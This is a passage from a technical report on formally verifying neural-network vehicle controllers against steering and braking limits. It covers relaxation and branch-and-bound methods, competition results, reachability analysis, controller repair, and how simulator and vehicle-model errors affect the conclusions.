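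This bound is above the running example's limit of 0.5 rad, so it can't prove that the network stays within the limit, even though the network never exceeds 0.4 rad. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic treats the x2 in the sum and the x2 in the difference as separate variables. The sum can only reach 2 if x2 is 1, and the difference can only reach 2 if x2 is −1, so no single input makes both reach 2.

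Cutting the range of x2 into four equal strips repairs most of the damage:

| x2 | Largest x1 + x2 | Largest x1 − x2 | Bound on δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strips cover all inputs, so δ never exceeds 0.5 rad, and the limit holds. With n strips the bound is 0.4 + 0.4/n. Proving a limit of 0.41 rad would take 40 strips, and no number of strips would be enough to prove a limit of 0.4 rad, even though the controller never exceeds it. A controller that reaches its limit is therefore much harder to verify than one that stays slightly below it. The method also scales badly with the number of inputs, since cutting the range of each of ten inputs into four parts gives about a million boxes.

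Lipschitz constants computed from the weights can be too large in the same way. Multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding the products gives 0.4 rad per unit for each input. The true constant for x2 is 0.2, because raising x2 increases one term and decreases the other. If each input can change by 0.05 in a control period, the computed constants allow a change of 0.04 rad, which equals the rate limit, but the largest possible change is 0.02 rad.

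### Linear relaxation, and branch and bound

Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The difficulty is the kink in the ReLU. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, ReLU(z) lies below the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The ReLU also never falls below 0 or z. The three lines form a triangle around the kink, and *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the ReLU with this triangular relaxation to keep its sets manageable.

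In the small network l is −2 and u is 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Inserting this for both neurons gives

δ ≤ 0.2·((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) + 0.2·((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 0.2·x1 + 0.4 ≤ 0.6

The two occurrences of x2 cancel, which they could not do with intervals, so the bound falls from 0.8 to 0.6 without any cutting, though it is still above 0.5.

Branch and bound closes the rest of the gap by splitting the problem into cases in which a neuron's input has a known sign, so that the ReLU is linear in each. If x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both positive, δ equals 0.4·x1, which is at most 0.4. If only x1 + x2 is positive, δ equals 0.2·(x1 + x2), which is also at most 0.4, and the same bound holds by symmetry if only x1 − x2 is positive. If neither is positive, δ is zero. The maximum over all four cases is therefore exactly 0.4.

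A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2^300 cases, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, which is too many to check individually. Verifiers can skip most of them because many neurons stay active or stay inactive across a given box of inputs, and because a case can be dropped once its bound proves that the limit holds. If the bound is too loose to prove this, verifiers split the case further or search it for a counterexample.

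### Results for networks alone

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for these verifiers. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 queries, each consisting of a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 queries, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote over two months of development, came second with 3,108.

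ACAS Xu, the benchmark closest to a vehicle controller, is a set of 45 networks that output turning advice for aircraft to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. The original verification took between seconds and days per query, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools resolved all 186 queries within the limit of about two minutes per query, and 139 of the properties were true. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation without branching, proved only 54 of them, which gives an idea of how much branching contributes.

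Two new benchmarks come closest to checking a rate limit, because both appear to compare two outputs. Judging by their names, one tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic and the other tests whether pairs of networks are equivalent. α,β-CROWN answered all 100 queries, 46 of them with a proof.

Verification tools still can't answer some harder queries. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the best tool answered 38 of 60 queries.

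A tool's answer can also be wrong. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT as incorrect or unsupported, 58 from nnenum, ten from ACT and one from α,β-CROWN. ACT also reported proofs for all 200 queries on two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers of that benchmark had removed most queries with counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof. Any result that matters is worth checking with a second verifier. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output their proofs, which a small independent program could then check.

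Rounding can also make verifiers disagree. On a new benchmark for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. So for at least one query, one tool proved a property that another refuted. This probably happened because verifiers model the network with exact numbers, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. The organisers penalised neither tool. The rules give full points to a counterexample that breaks the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but don't let it overrule a proof. For a steering command, 0.0001 rad is nearly 5 per cent of the change that the jerk limit allows per control period at 25 m/s. Proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.0020 instead of 0.0022 rad, avoids the problem.

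### One cycle of reachability analysis

A proof about the network alone is enough for a fixed limit on the command. It can also cover the speed-dependent angle limit if speed is one of the network's inputs. The tester divides the speed range into strips and applies the strictest limit in each. For a strip from 24 to 25 m/s, this makes the check at most 8 per cent stricter than necessary.

But a box of inputs contains combinations that the car never reaches, such as a large offset together with a large heading error at motorway speed. If the network breaks a limit only there, the proof fails for no practical reason. Reachability analysis narrows the inputs down to states that the closed loop can actually enter. The procedure in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) bounds all successors of a set of states and repeats this step by step. For a car, one cycle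 looks like this:

1. Take a box of possible states.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give on that box.
3. With the vehicle model, enclose every state the car can pass through during the next 0.1 s, while the command stays constant.
4. Compare the commands and these states with the limits.
5. Enclose the states at the end of the period and start again from there.

The bounds can be calculated by hand if the steering controller from the Lipschitz example steers by exactly 0.005 rad per metre of offset and 0.1 rad per radian of heading error, always back towards the lane centre. The car starts within 0.2 m of the centre and within 0.01 rad of the road's direction, so the command lies within ±0.002 rad. At 25 m/s, a heading error of 0.01 rad moves the car 0.025 m sideways in 0.1 s, so the new offset is at most 0.225 m. A command of 0.002 rad turns the car by 0.0019 rad in the same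 time, so the new heading error is at most 0.0119 rad.

The heading range has grown, although the controller always steers against the error. Step 2 reduced the command to a range, and the analysis no longer knows that a car pointing left is also steering right. Keeping the command as a function of the state removes this mistake. A second one remains, because step 5 draws a new box around a set that is really a slanted parallelogram, and the next cycle starts from the corners of that box too. Specialists call this the wrapping effect, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) blames it for the rapidly growing errors of early tools. The largest possible offset comes out as follows:

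| Time | Command as a separate range | Command as a function of the state, new box each period | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 1 s | 0.78 m | 0.48 m | 0.27 m |
| 2 s | 3.5 m | 0.97 m | 0.10 m |
| 5 s | 324 m | 7.5 m | 0.03 m |

The car settles towards the centre of the lane, while the crude analysis gives an upper bound of 324 m on its distance from the centre. All three columns give correct upper bounds, but the first two soon become too loose to be useful.

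The rate limit is even more sensitive. The commands lie within ±0.0020 rad in the first control period and ±0.0021 rad in the second. If these ranges are treated as independent, the command could change by 0.0041 rad between periods, a rate of 0.041 rad/s, which is nearly twice the limit of 0.022 rad/s. The Lipschitz argument, applied to the same start box, gives a bound of 0.0031 rad/s, and the true maximum is 0.0013 rad/s. Adding the previous command to the state therefore helps only if the tool also tracks how that command depends on the state.

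Tools reduce this growth in several ways. They can replace boxes with shapes that lean or curve, such as zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, cut the start set into smaller pieces and analyse each one, or treat several control periods as one large problem, without a new box between periods. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this last approach "symbolic" analysis, and calls analysis one step at a time "concrete". For the linear controller above, a symbolic analysis over 50 periods would reproduce the last column of the table. For a neural network, it must include a copy of the network for every period. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that its exact sets grow with the number of neurons whose sign is uncertain, which rises with the size of the start set, the size of the network and the number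 of steps.

### From a few seconds to unlimited time

An analysis that covers five seconds of driving doesn't prove that the limits hold afterward. This time restriction can be removed with an invariant, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside.

In the example, every trajectory is within 0.10 m of the lane centre and 0.0074 rad of the road's direction after two seconds. These states all lie inside the start box, so the bounds for the first two seconds also hold for the next two, and for every two seconds after that. The offset therefore never exceeds 0.29 m, its bound for the first two seconds, and the states visited in that time form an invariant. The proof works only if the speed, road and controller stay the same and the analysis is tight enough. The second method in the table gives an offset bound of 0.97 m after two seconds, so it would never show that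 the car has returned to the start box.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-step version of this test. After each control period, its program checks whether the new set of states lies inside the previous one. If it does and no unsafe state has appeared, the result holds for unlimited time.

Another method is to guess an invariant and then check it. The guess is a function V of the state, often a neural network itself, and the candidate set contains all states with V below some value c. The verifier must prove that every state in the set satisfies the limits and that one control period from any of them leads back into the set. Checking this single step covers unlimited time, without computing sets that grow with each step. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 had 12 such queries for control tasks with two to six state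 variables. Three tools answered all of them, proving six and refuting six. For a car, the hard part is finding a V that passes, and a failed guess does not show that the controller is bad.

### Results for the closed loop

ARCH-COMP, the source of the falsification results above, has a separate category for proofs about neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools that attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The table shows computing times for seven cases. "Undecided" means the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

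| Benchmark | Driving or flying time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Car steering to a goal | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |
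| Cart-pole | 10 s | 227 s, smaller start set | undecided | no result |

In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front suddenly brakes, and the network must keep its car at least 10 m behind, plus the distance it travels in 1.4 s. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and a control period of 0.1 s. The start set is narrow, since each car's speed varies by only 0.2 m/s and the initial gap is at least 79 m, where about 52 m would be enough. To cover all speeds from 20 to 35 m/s for both cars, CORA would need 5,625 such start sets, or about five hours if each took 3.2 s. That is feasible, but verification would be harder for smaller gaps and might fail.

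The car that steers to a goal is the example closest to this report's subject, because a network that learned from an MPC controls both its acceleration and its turning. Three tools proved that the car reaches the goal within ten seconds from any start in a region of 5 cm by 5 cm, with a heading range of 0.01 rad and a speed range of 0.01 m/s.

The navigation benchmark, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, includes two networks of the same size. Standard reinforcement learning produced one. Robust training produced the other by adjusting the weights to suit small sets of states instead of single states. CORA needed 412 s for the standard network, because it had to split the start set repeatedly, and 2.3 s for the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the start set into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one. The choice of training method therefore matters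 to anyone who plans to prove something about a controller. But robust training does not guarantee that a controller will stay within its limits. In a double-pendulum benchmark, three tools showed that the "more robust" of two controllers breaks its limits.

The docking problem remained undecided for another year. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the set it computed grew explosively. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the competition's only nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. The start set probably adds to the difficulty, because at its worst corner the craft moves at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, which leaves almost no room for error. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of initial speeds. A car's steering limits similarly depend on its speed, and a proof about them will be easier if the start set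 keeps some distance from the limit.

CORA could verify the cart-pole, a pole balancing on a moving cart, only when each of the four start variables was limited to 40 per cent of its original range, which leaves 0.4^4, or about 2.6 per cent, of the original volume. The controller acts every 0.02 s, so ten seconds contain 500 cycles, and each cycle can enlarge the computed set of possible states. Covering the original start set would take at least 81 boxes of the smaller size. Verifying 81 boxes at 227 s each would take about five hours, provided that every attempt succeeds.

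The organisers used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, and the returning tools verified essentially the same cases. JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them. The tools' relative speed varies greatly between benchmarks, so it is worth trying more than one. CORA was a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor but three times slower on standard navigation.

These tools search for a violation before they attempt a proof. CORA simulates random runs first, and if one breaks the requirement, it recomputes that run with rigorous bounds to rule out numerical error. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that random sampling found most of the failing trajectories in its experiments. The computationally intensive analysis is then needed only for the parts of the start set where sampling finds no violation.

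### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails without a counterexample, the controller may have a rare fault, or the computed set may be too large. Retraining is unattractive because it changes the controller everywhere and can introduce new faults. ReachECO, which Kresse and colleagues published in November 2026, changes only the commands that prevent a proof.

The analysis works with controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which learn by gradient descent like a neural network but translate exactly into a digital circuit of lookup tables. Because the command is constant within a cell, the analysis doesn't have to bound a network's output, which removes one source of error.

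ReachECO runs the reachability analysis forward until some box of states leads to an unsafe state, then looks for another command in that cell from which the car can continue safely. Often none exists, as when a car is already so close and so fast that it will collide even with full braking. ReachECO then goes back one control period and looks for a command there that keeps the car safe for one more period. It repeats this until it finds such a command or reaches the start. Repairs for different boxes can require different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one assignment that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller. The analysis then resumes from the earliest period that the changes affect.

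Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the period it states, under the vehicle model. If the search fails, ReachECO returns "unknown". They tested it on three tasks:

- **Cruise control.** The car must not hit a slower car ahead. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took about 2 s when it knew in advance from which states a collision is unavoidable, and 19 s when it knew only what a collision is. With that advance knowledge, it changed 8 per cent of the commands. Retraining on the failures also led to a proof, but changed 97 per cent.
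- **Docking.** ReachECO obtained proofs for three controllers up to the moment of docking. For the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. These were not the networks from ARCH-COMP, so that benchmark remains open.
- **Navigation of a small car.** The original controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations, but the analysis found a possible violation after three control periods. ReachECO repaired it in 42 s by changing 39 cells.

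In the navigation case, a thousand clean runs are still consistent with a fault in up to 0.3 per cent of runs, and the simulated car almost never visited several of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether these cells contained real faults or the computed set was too large, but this no longer matters for the repaired controller.

Their cruise control proof covers collisions, and the 19 s version used full braking as its only alternative command. Such a repair could break a comfort limit of 3 m/s². The method can respect that limit if the user excludes all stronger commands from the permitted repairs, but some controllers may then be impossible to repair. A steering rate limit would need the previous command as an additional state variable, which multiplies the number of cells. The search already takes a lot of computation when the repair must be made many periods before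 the violation, even though all three tasks have few state variables.

### Controllers that use a camera

All the closed-loop results so far concern controllers that receive a few numbers, such as speed and distance. A camera image has at least hundreds of inputs, usually millions. Splitting the range of each pixel in two divides the input space into 2^128 boxes, even for an image of 8 × 16 pixels. Nobody can write down the set of all pixel values that look like a road, so it is also unclear which images the proof should cover.

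In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems for an aircraft that steers along a runway at 5 m/s. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the camera image for a given position and heading. Two further inputs represent variation such as the visibility of the centre line. Together, the generator and the controller form one network with four inputs, which ordinary tools can analyse. They used this network to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre.

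This proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of one 200 m stretch of runway, so the proof does not cover snow or types of shadow that those images lack. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could make. One of their simplified generators produced too little variety, so a proof based on it would have covered less than it appeared to.

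Computing power no longer limits verification for such small images. VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 queries about a joined network of this kind for the same taxiing task, and nine tools solved all of them. The open problem is whether the generator represents the real camera well enough, which a verifier cannot determine.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids modeling the camera or its images. It assumes that the error in the camera system's estimate of the car's state never exceeds a given bound, and computes all states from which the worst possible sequence of errors leads to failure. However, someone has to justify the bound, and a bound large enough for every image makes the analysis pessimistic.

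The pessimism is severe for steering rates. If the measured offset can be wrong by 0.2 m in either direction, the error can change by 0.4 m from one control period to the next. For the controller in the worked example, that changes the command by 0.002 rad, a rate of 0.02 rad/s. This is nearly the whole limit at 25 m/s, even if the car's true offset has not changed. A bound on how fast the error can change would help more than a smaller bound on the error itself.

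### Network size, undecided cases and the vehicle model

Verifiers can handle large networks when they check a single query. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights. In closed-loop verification, the error from each cycle carries into the next, and the networks are far smaller. None of the ARCH-COMP controllers has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. A network that drives a car from camera images is well beyond these sizes.

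More computing power will not resolve every "undecided" result. Kresse and colleagues point out that computing exactly which states a system can reach is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with switching, meaning no program can answer every such question correctly in finite time. Verifiers therefore compute sets larger than the exact ones. When such a set touches a limit, the proof fails, but the controller may still stay within its limits. A report should list these cases separately from violations, along with the part of the start set each one concerns.

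Every closed-loop proof holds only for the vehicle model it uses. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a network keeps a pendulum within its limits when the network updates its command every 0.05 s, as the benchmark prescribes. Another tool, immrax, found a violation with the same network. Its result is also correct, but for a model in which the command changes continuously.

A car's steering delay has a similar effect. With a dead time of 0.24 s between command and response, as in TIER IV's simulator, the wheels still follow old commands while the network issues new ones. A model that includes this delay has to store the last three commands, which adds three variables to the state. Splitting the range of each variable into four pieces multiplies the work by 64. Other differences between the model and the car can be included as a disturbance with a known range. The ARCH-COMP car model, for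 example, allows an error of ±0.0001 in its acceleration. The proof then holds for every car whose behaviour stays within that range, but a wider range makes the computed sets larger and the proof less likely to succeed.

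## When the simulator differs from the specification or the car

Simulated runs and closed-loop proofs both use a vehicle model to compute what the car does after each command. If the model is wrong, a controller can pass every check and still break a limit on the road. The simulator may also differ from the written specification, and then the check tests something other than what its users think.

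### Where the model can be wrong

The kinematic bicycle model leaves out tyre slip. In a bend, an ordinary car's tyres point slightly away from the direction in which they move, usually more at the front than at the back, so the front wheels have to turn further than the model predicts. The extra angle is roughly proportional to the lateral acceleration, and 0.0025 rad for each m/s² is plausible for a family car. At 25 m/s in a bend of 250 m radius, the car in the running example then needs a steering angle of 0.017 rad, while the model predicts 0.011 rad. A check that uses the kinematic formula's limit of 0.013 rad would wrongly report a violation, since the lateral acceleration is 2.5 m/s², within the limit of 3 m/s².

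The car can also turn more sharply than the model predicts, for example when heavy luggage makes the rear tyres slip more than the front ones. With an extra steering angle of −0.001 rad for each m/s² of lateral acceleration, the permitted 0.013 rad produces 3.9 m/s². Checking the lateral acceleration itself is safer for a real car or a simulator with a tyre model.

Load and road slope mainly affect braking and forward acceleration. Suppose the car applies a fixed brake force for each acceleration command, and engineers tuned those forces for a loaded weight of 1,900 kg. The force that slows the loaded car at 3 m/s² slows the empty 1,500 kg car at 3.8 m/s². On a 5 per cent uphill slope, gravity adds 0.5 m/s² to that. Many cars correct for this by measuring their own acceleration, but the correction takes time.

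Actuators also respond late. With a steering delay of 0.2 s, a car at 25 m/s travels 5 m before the wheels react to a command. A network trained without this delay may keep adding steering because the car has not yet turned, and then have to steer back. This increases the steering rate, which is the signal closest to its limit at motorway speed.

The model also includes other drivers, and the simulated ones may rarely brake hard. Finally, the simulator computes motion in small time steps, and steps that are too long distort the result. Both problems occurred in a study of highway driving.

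### A "brake" action that could accelerate the car

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) addresses the ABZ'25 case study, a public challenge whose organisers supplied a written specification, trained networks and a configuration of the highway-env simulator. In the single-lane version, a network drives on a straight road by choosing to brake, idle or accelerate, and it must not hit other cars.

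Prebet and colleagues first proved that a car following another will never hit it, however long the trip, if its controller obeys one rule. After each action, the car must still be able to stop without a collision by braking from the next control step, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The proof allows the reaction time and the brake force to vary within bounds, and it covers every controller that follows the rule. They still had to check whether a particular network follows it.

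The supplied networks' actions did not match the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, the three actions adjusted a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a simple controller brought the car to that speed. If the car was moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated.

Prebet and colleagues switched to a setting in which the actions set the acceleration directly, and trained a new network. This setting can also be misconfigured. It takes the smallest and largest acceleration, and if a user enters a list of the three actions instead, the simulator spreads the accelerations between the first two entries. If those are "brake" and "idle", the car can't speed up.

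The new network drove without crashing in the ordinary simulator, where other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules for studying traffic jams, and rarely brake hard. Prebet and colleagues then made the car ahead perform an emergency stop and limited the network's car to the weakest braking that the specification guarantees. The network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although a crash was avoidable from every start state. Because the test changed both the other car's behavior and the braking limit, this figure does not show how much each contributed. In the same test, the car never crashed when a monitor or shield replaced unsafe actions.

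They also ran NCubeV, a verifier that can handle the squared speeds in the rule, to find every state in which the network chooses an action the rule forbids. After 3.6 hours it returned 14,917 unsafe regions, each with a representative state. Simulations based on these states produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

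For a second network, Prebet and colleagues changed the training so that other cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step. They ensured that a crash was avoidable from at least 80 per cent of the start states, and fixed the braking strength at 5 m/s². They kept the network small, at two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time can grow exponentially with network size. This time, the network did not crash in 1,000 runs with emergency stops ahead, but NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions.

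| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency stops ahead | 996 | 0 |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes simulated from these regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes simulated from these regions, emergency stops ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network's regions led to more crashes, but that network is not necessarily worse than the first, because the two verifications differed. The first covered two cars and the second covered up to five, and they used different braking assumptions.

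### Why the clean runs and the unsafe regions are compatible

None of the 1,000 runs crashed, which gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.3 per cent of runs drawn in the same way would crash. The verifier covered all states in which a crash is still avoidable, including those that the simulator rarely or never generates. Prebet and colleagues suspect that the simulator draws its start states from a small part of the permitted range.

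A network can also behave well in ordinary runs because it never reaches the states it handles badly. Suppose it drives at 30 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s. Both cars are 5 m long and can brake at 5 m/s², and the control period is 1 s. Their stopping distances are 90 m and 40 m, so a crash is avoidable only if their centres are more than 55 m apart. If the network idles for a second, its car travels 30 m before it can brake, so the rule permits idling only when the centres are more than 85 m apart.

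Idling at 70 m therefore breaks the rule, because the cars collide if the car ahead makes an emergency stop at that moment. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the gap is still 60 m a second later and the network can brake then. A network that always brakes at 100 m does not reach this state from an ordinary start, so ordinary runs do not show what it would do there. On the road, it could reach this state when another car cuts in or when a driver switches the system on in traffic.

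A verifier divides the state space into pieces, so a single connected set of unsafe states can appear as thousands of regions that together may take up very little of the space. The number of regions is therefore not a probability either. The useful next step is to find out whether the closed loop can reach these regions, for example by adding cut-ins to the test runs.

This study concerns collisions on one straight lane, and its networks do not steer, so these counts don't show how often a network would break a steering limit. But steering commands can be mixed up in the same way as the "brake" action. If a network outputs a steering rate and the simulator treats it as a steering angle, every result is wrong. Replacing the network with constant commands reveals such errors as well as clipping. The tester can command gentle braking from several speeds and a small steering angle to the left,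 then compare the car's response with the specification.

When the simulator and the specification disagree, either may be wrong. Prebet and colleagues followed the written specification and changed the simulator, but they note that a specification may not always exist. Without one, the tester has to find out what the real car does.

### Errors from the integration step

For the second network, some of the crashes also happened when Prebet and colleagues made the car brake as hard as it could instead of following the network. This happened in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with emergency stops ahead. The proof rules out these braking crashes, which came from the simulator's integration method. In the example they show, the crash disappears when the simulator takes 100 steps per second instead of 10. In almost all cases, the crash that the network itself caused remained at 100 steps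 per second.

The simulator used Euler's method, which keeps the speed fixed during each time step at its value from the start of the step, so a braking car travels too far. The stopping distance from speed v is too long by v·h/2, where h is the length of the step. With h = 0.1 s, a car braking at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s stops after 91.5 m instead of 90 m, and one braking from 20 m/s stops after 41 m instead of 40 m. If the faster car is behind, the final gap is 0.5 m too small, so two cars that should stop 0.3 m apart collide in the simulation. With h = 0.01 s, the error in the gap is 0.05 m and the cars don't collide. The error has the opposite sign for an accelerating car, so a simulation with a coarse step can also miss a crash.

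Steering can go wrong more severely. The steering actuator in the check of a recorded run is a first-order lag with a time constant of 0.05 s. At each step of h seconds, Euler's method reduces the gap between the commanded and actual wheel angles by the ratio h/0.05 times the gap. With a step of 0.1 s, that ratio is 2, so the wheels overshoot the commanded angle by as much as they had lagged behind it.

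| Integration step | Gap left after 0.1 s |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | −100% |
| 0.05 s | 0% |
| 0.02 s | 8% |
| 0.01 s | 11% |
| 0.001 s | 13.3% |
| Exact solution | 13.5% |

After the steering command changes by 0.03 rad, the wheels simulated with the 0.1 s step swing back and forth at 0.6 rad/s for as long as the command stays constant. The checker would report a steering rate violation in every sample, although the real wheels would exceed 0.4 rad/s for only about 20 ms.

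The tester can choose a time step by halving it, repeating the runs and comparing the margins. Once the step is short enough, the error of Euler's method is proportional to the step length, so the change in the margins after halving is about equal to the error that remains. The step is fine enough if that change is small compared with the smallest margin.

### Comparing the simulator with measured drives

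The first comparison leaves the controller out. The tester records the commands and the achieved values in a real car, feeds the same commands to the simulated car from the same starting state, and compares the achieved values. If the controller were in the loop, it could compensate for errors in the vehicle model and hide them. The recordings need to include manoeuvres that bring out the likely errors in each signal:

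| Signal | Manoeuvres | Errors they reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Sudden braking and acceleration commands at several speeds, with the car empty and loaded, uphill and downhill | Delay, overshoot, wrong mass, missing slope |
| Steering angle | Driving in a circle at slowly increasing speed, in both directions | Offset of the wheels, missing tyre slip |
| Steering rate | Sudden steering commands, then left-right steering at increasing frequency | Delay, lag, wrong top speed of the steering motor |

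If the tester uses some of these drives to tune the model, the tester must use others to judge it. If the tester filters the noisy measured signal, the simulated signal needs the same filter. Otherwise, the comparison will show differences that the filter caused.

The most common error measure is the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared error. It is a poor guide to limits because it hides short errors. If a simulator is exact for a minute except for 0.1 s when it understates the steering rate by 0.3 rad/s, the RMS error is only 0.012 rad/s. For a limit check, the more important figure is how far the real peak exceeds the simulated one.

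Testers should measure timing errors separately from errors in the signal's shape. If the simulated wheels turn at 0.4 rad/s but start 0.05 s too early, the angle is wrong by 0.02 rad throughout the movement, even though the shape is correct. The tester can shift the simulated signal in time until it fits best, then report the shift and the remaining error.

The second comparison includes the controller, which drives the real and the simulated car through the same scenario. The checker computes the margin for each car. The difference between the two margins is the model error that matters for the limits, and it includes the effect of the controller reacting to how each car responds.

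### A steering model tested on a small car

Experiments with a 1:10-scale racing car show how much the vehicle model can affect steering. In *Trajectory Planning and Control near the Limits*, Piccinini, Zambiasi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the steering angle the car needs for a given path, speed and acceleration. The network's structure accounts for the difference between the real angle and the kinematic one. They trained it on about 18 seconds of driving and compared its predictions with the measured angle over another 6 seconds.

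The new model's RMS error was 0.0326, presumably in radians, although the published table gives the unit as metres. An older model had an error of 0.0365. The new model left 3.3 per cent of the variance in the steering angle unexplained, so its typical error was 18 per cent (the square root of 0.033) of the typical variation in the angle. The trained weights also showed a delay of about 0.2 s in the steering.

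Piccinini and colleagues then drove the car with two path-following methods. Each method computed the steering angle with either the kinematic bicycle formula or the trained network. These laps followed a path planned for lateral accelerations of up to 3 m/s².

| Path-following method | RMS steering rate, kinematic formula | RMS steering rate, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Circular arcs | 0.132 rad/s | 0.084 rad/s |
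| Curves with gradually changing curvature | 0.215 rad/s | 0.092 rad/s |

The trained network also reduced the average distance from the path from about 5.1 cm to 4.1 cm, so the car steered less abruptly and more accurately when the controller had a better model of it. In a simulator that uses the kinematic model, the kinematic formula would be exactly right, and the controllers that rely on it would probably steer more smoothly than they did on the real car. A check in that simulator would then understate their steering rates, which is dangerous because a controller could pass the check and still exceed the limit on the real car. These results come from a tiny car on an indoor track, and the network is a steering model rather than a complete simulator.

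### Subtracting the model error from the margin

Suppose the controller completes 1,000 simulated runs, then drives 60 scenarios in both the simulator and the real car. For simplicity, assume that all the worst moments occur at 25 m/s. The model error is the largest amount by which a simulated margin exceeded the real one in the 60 pairs.

| Signal | Limit | Largest simulated value | Simulated margin | Model error | Margin left |
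|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 3 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Steering angle | 0.013 rad | 0.0095 rad | 0.0035 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 |
| Steering rate | 0.022 rad/s | 0.016 rad/s | 0.006 | 0.008 | **−0.002** |

Braking and steering angle still pass. The steering rate result is inconclusive because the simulated car stayed within the limit but the real one might not. The developers can improve the steering actuator model, make the controller steer more gently, or measure the steering rate in the real car for the scenarios with the smallest margins.

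How much such a result proves depends on how the tester chose the 60 scenarios. If they were a random sample from the same distribution as the 1,000 runs, then at most 4.9 per cent of drives have a braking model error above 0.25 m/s², and at most 0.3 per cent have a simulated margin below 0.4 m/s², each with 95 per cent confidence. A real drive can break the braking limit only if at least one of these conditions holds. At most 5.2 per cent of real drives therefore break the limit, with 90 per cent confidence because either bound could be wrong.

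But if the car broke no braking limit in the 60 real drives, those drives alone support a bound of 4.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so by this strict reckoning the simulations added nothing. They are valuable only if there is good reason to believe that the model error stays small in unmeasured conditions. For example, if the braking error is about the same at 20 and 30 m/s, it is unlikely to be much larger at 25 m/s. Small errors on dry roads, however, are no evidence about ice. In practice, testers choose track manoeuvres because they are demanding, so no exact percentage applies, and the case for the simulator rests on this kind of engineering argument.

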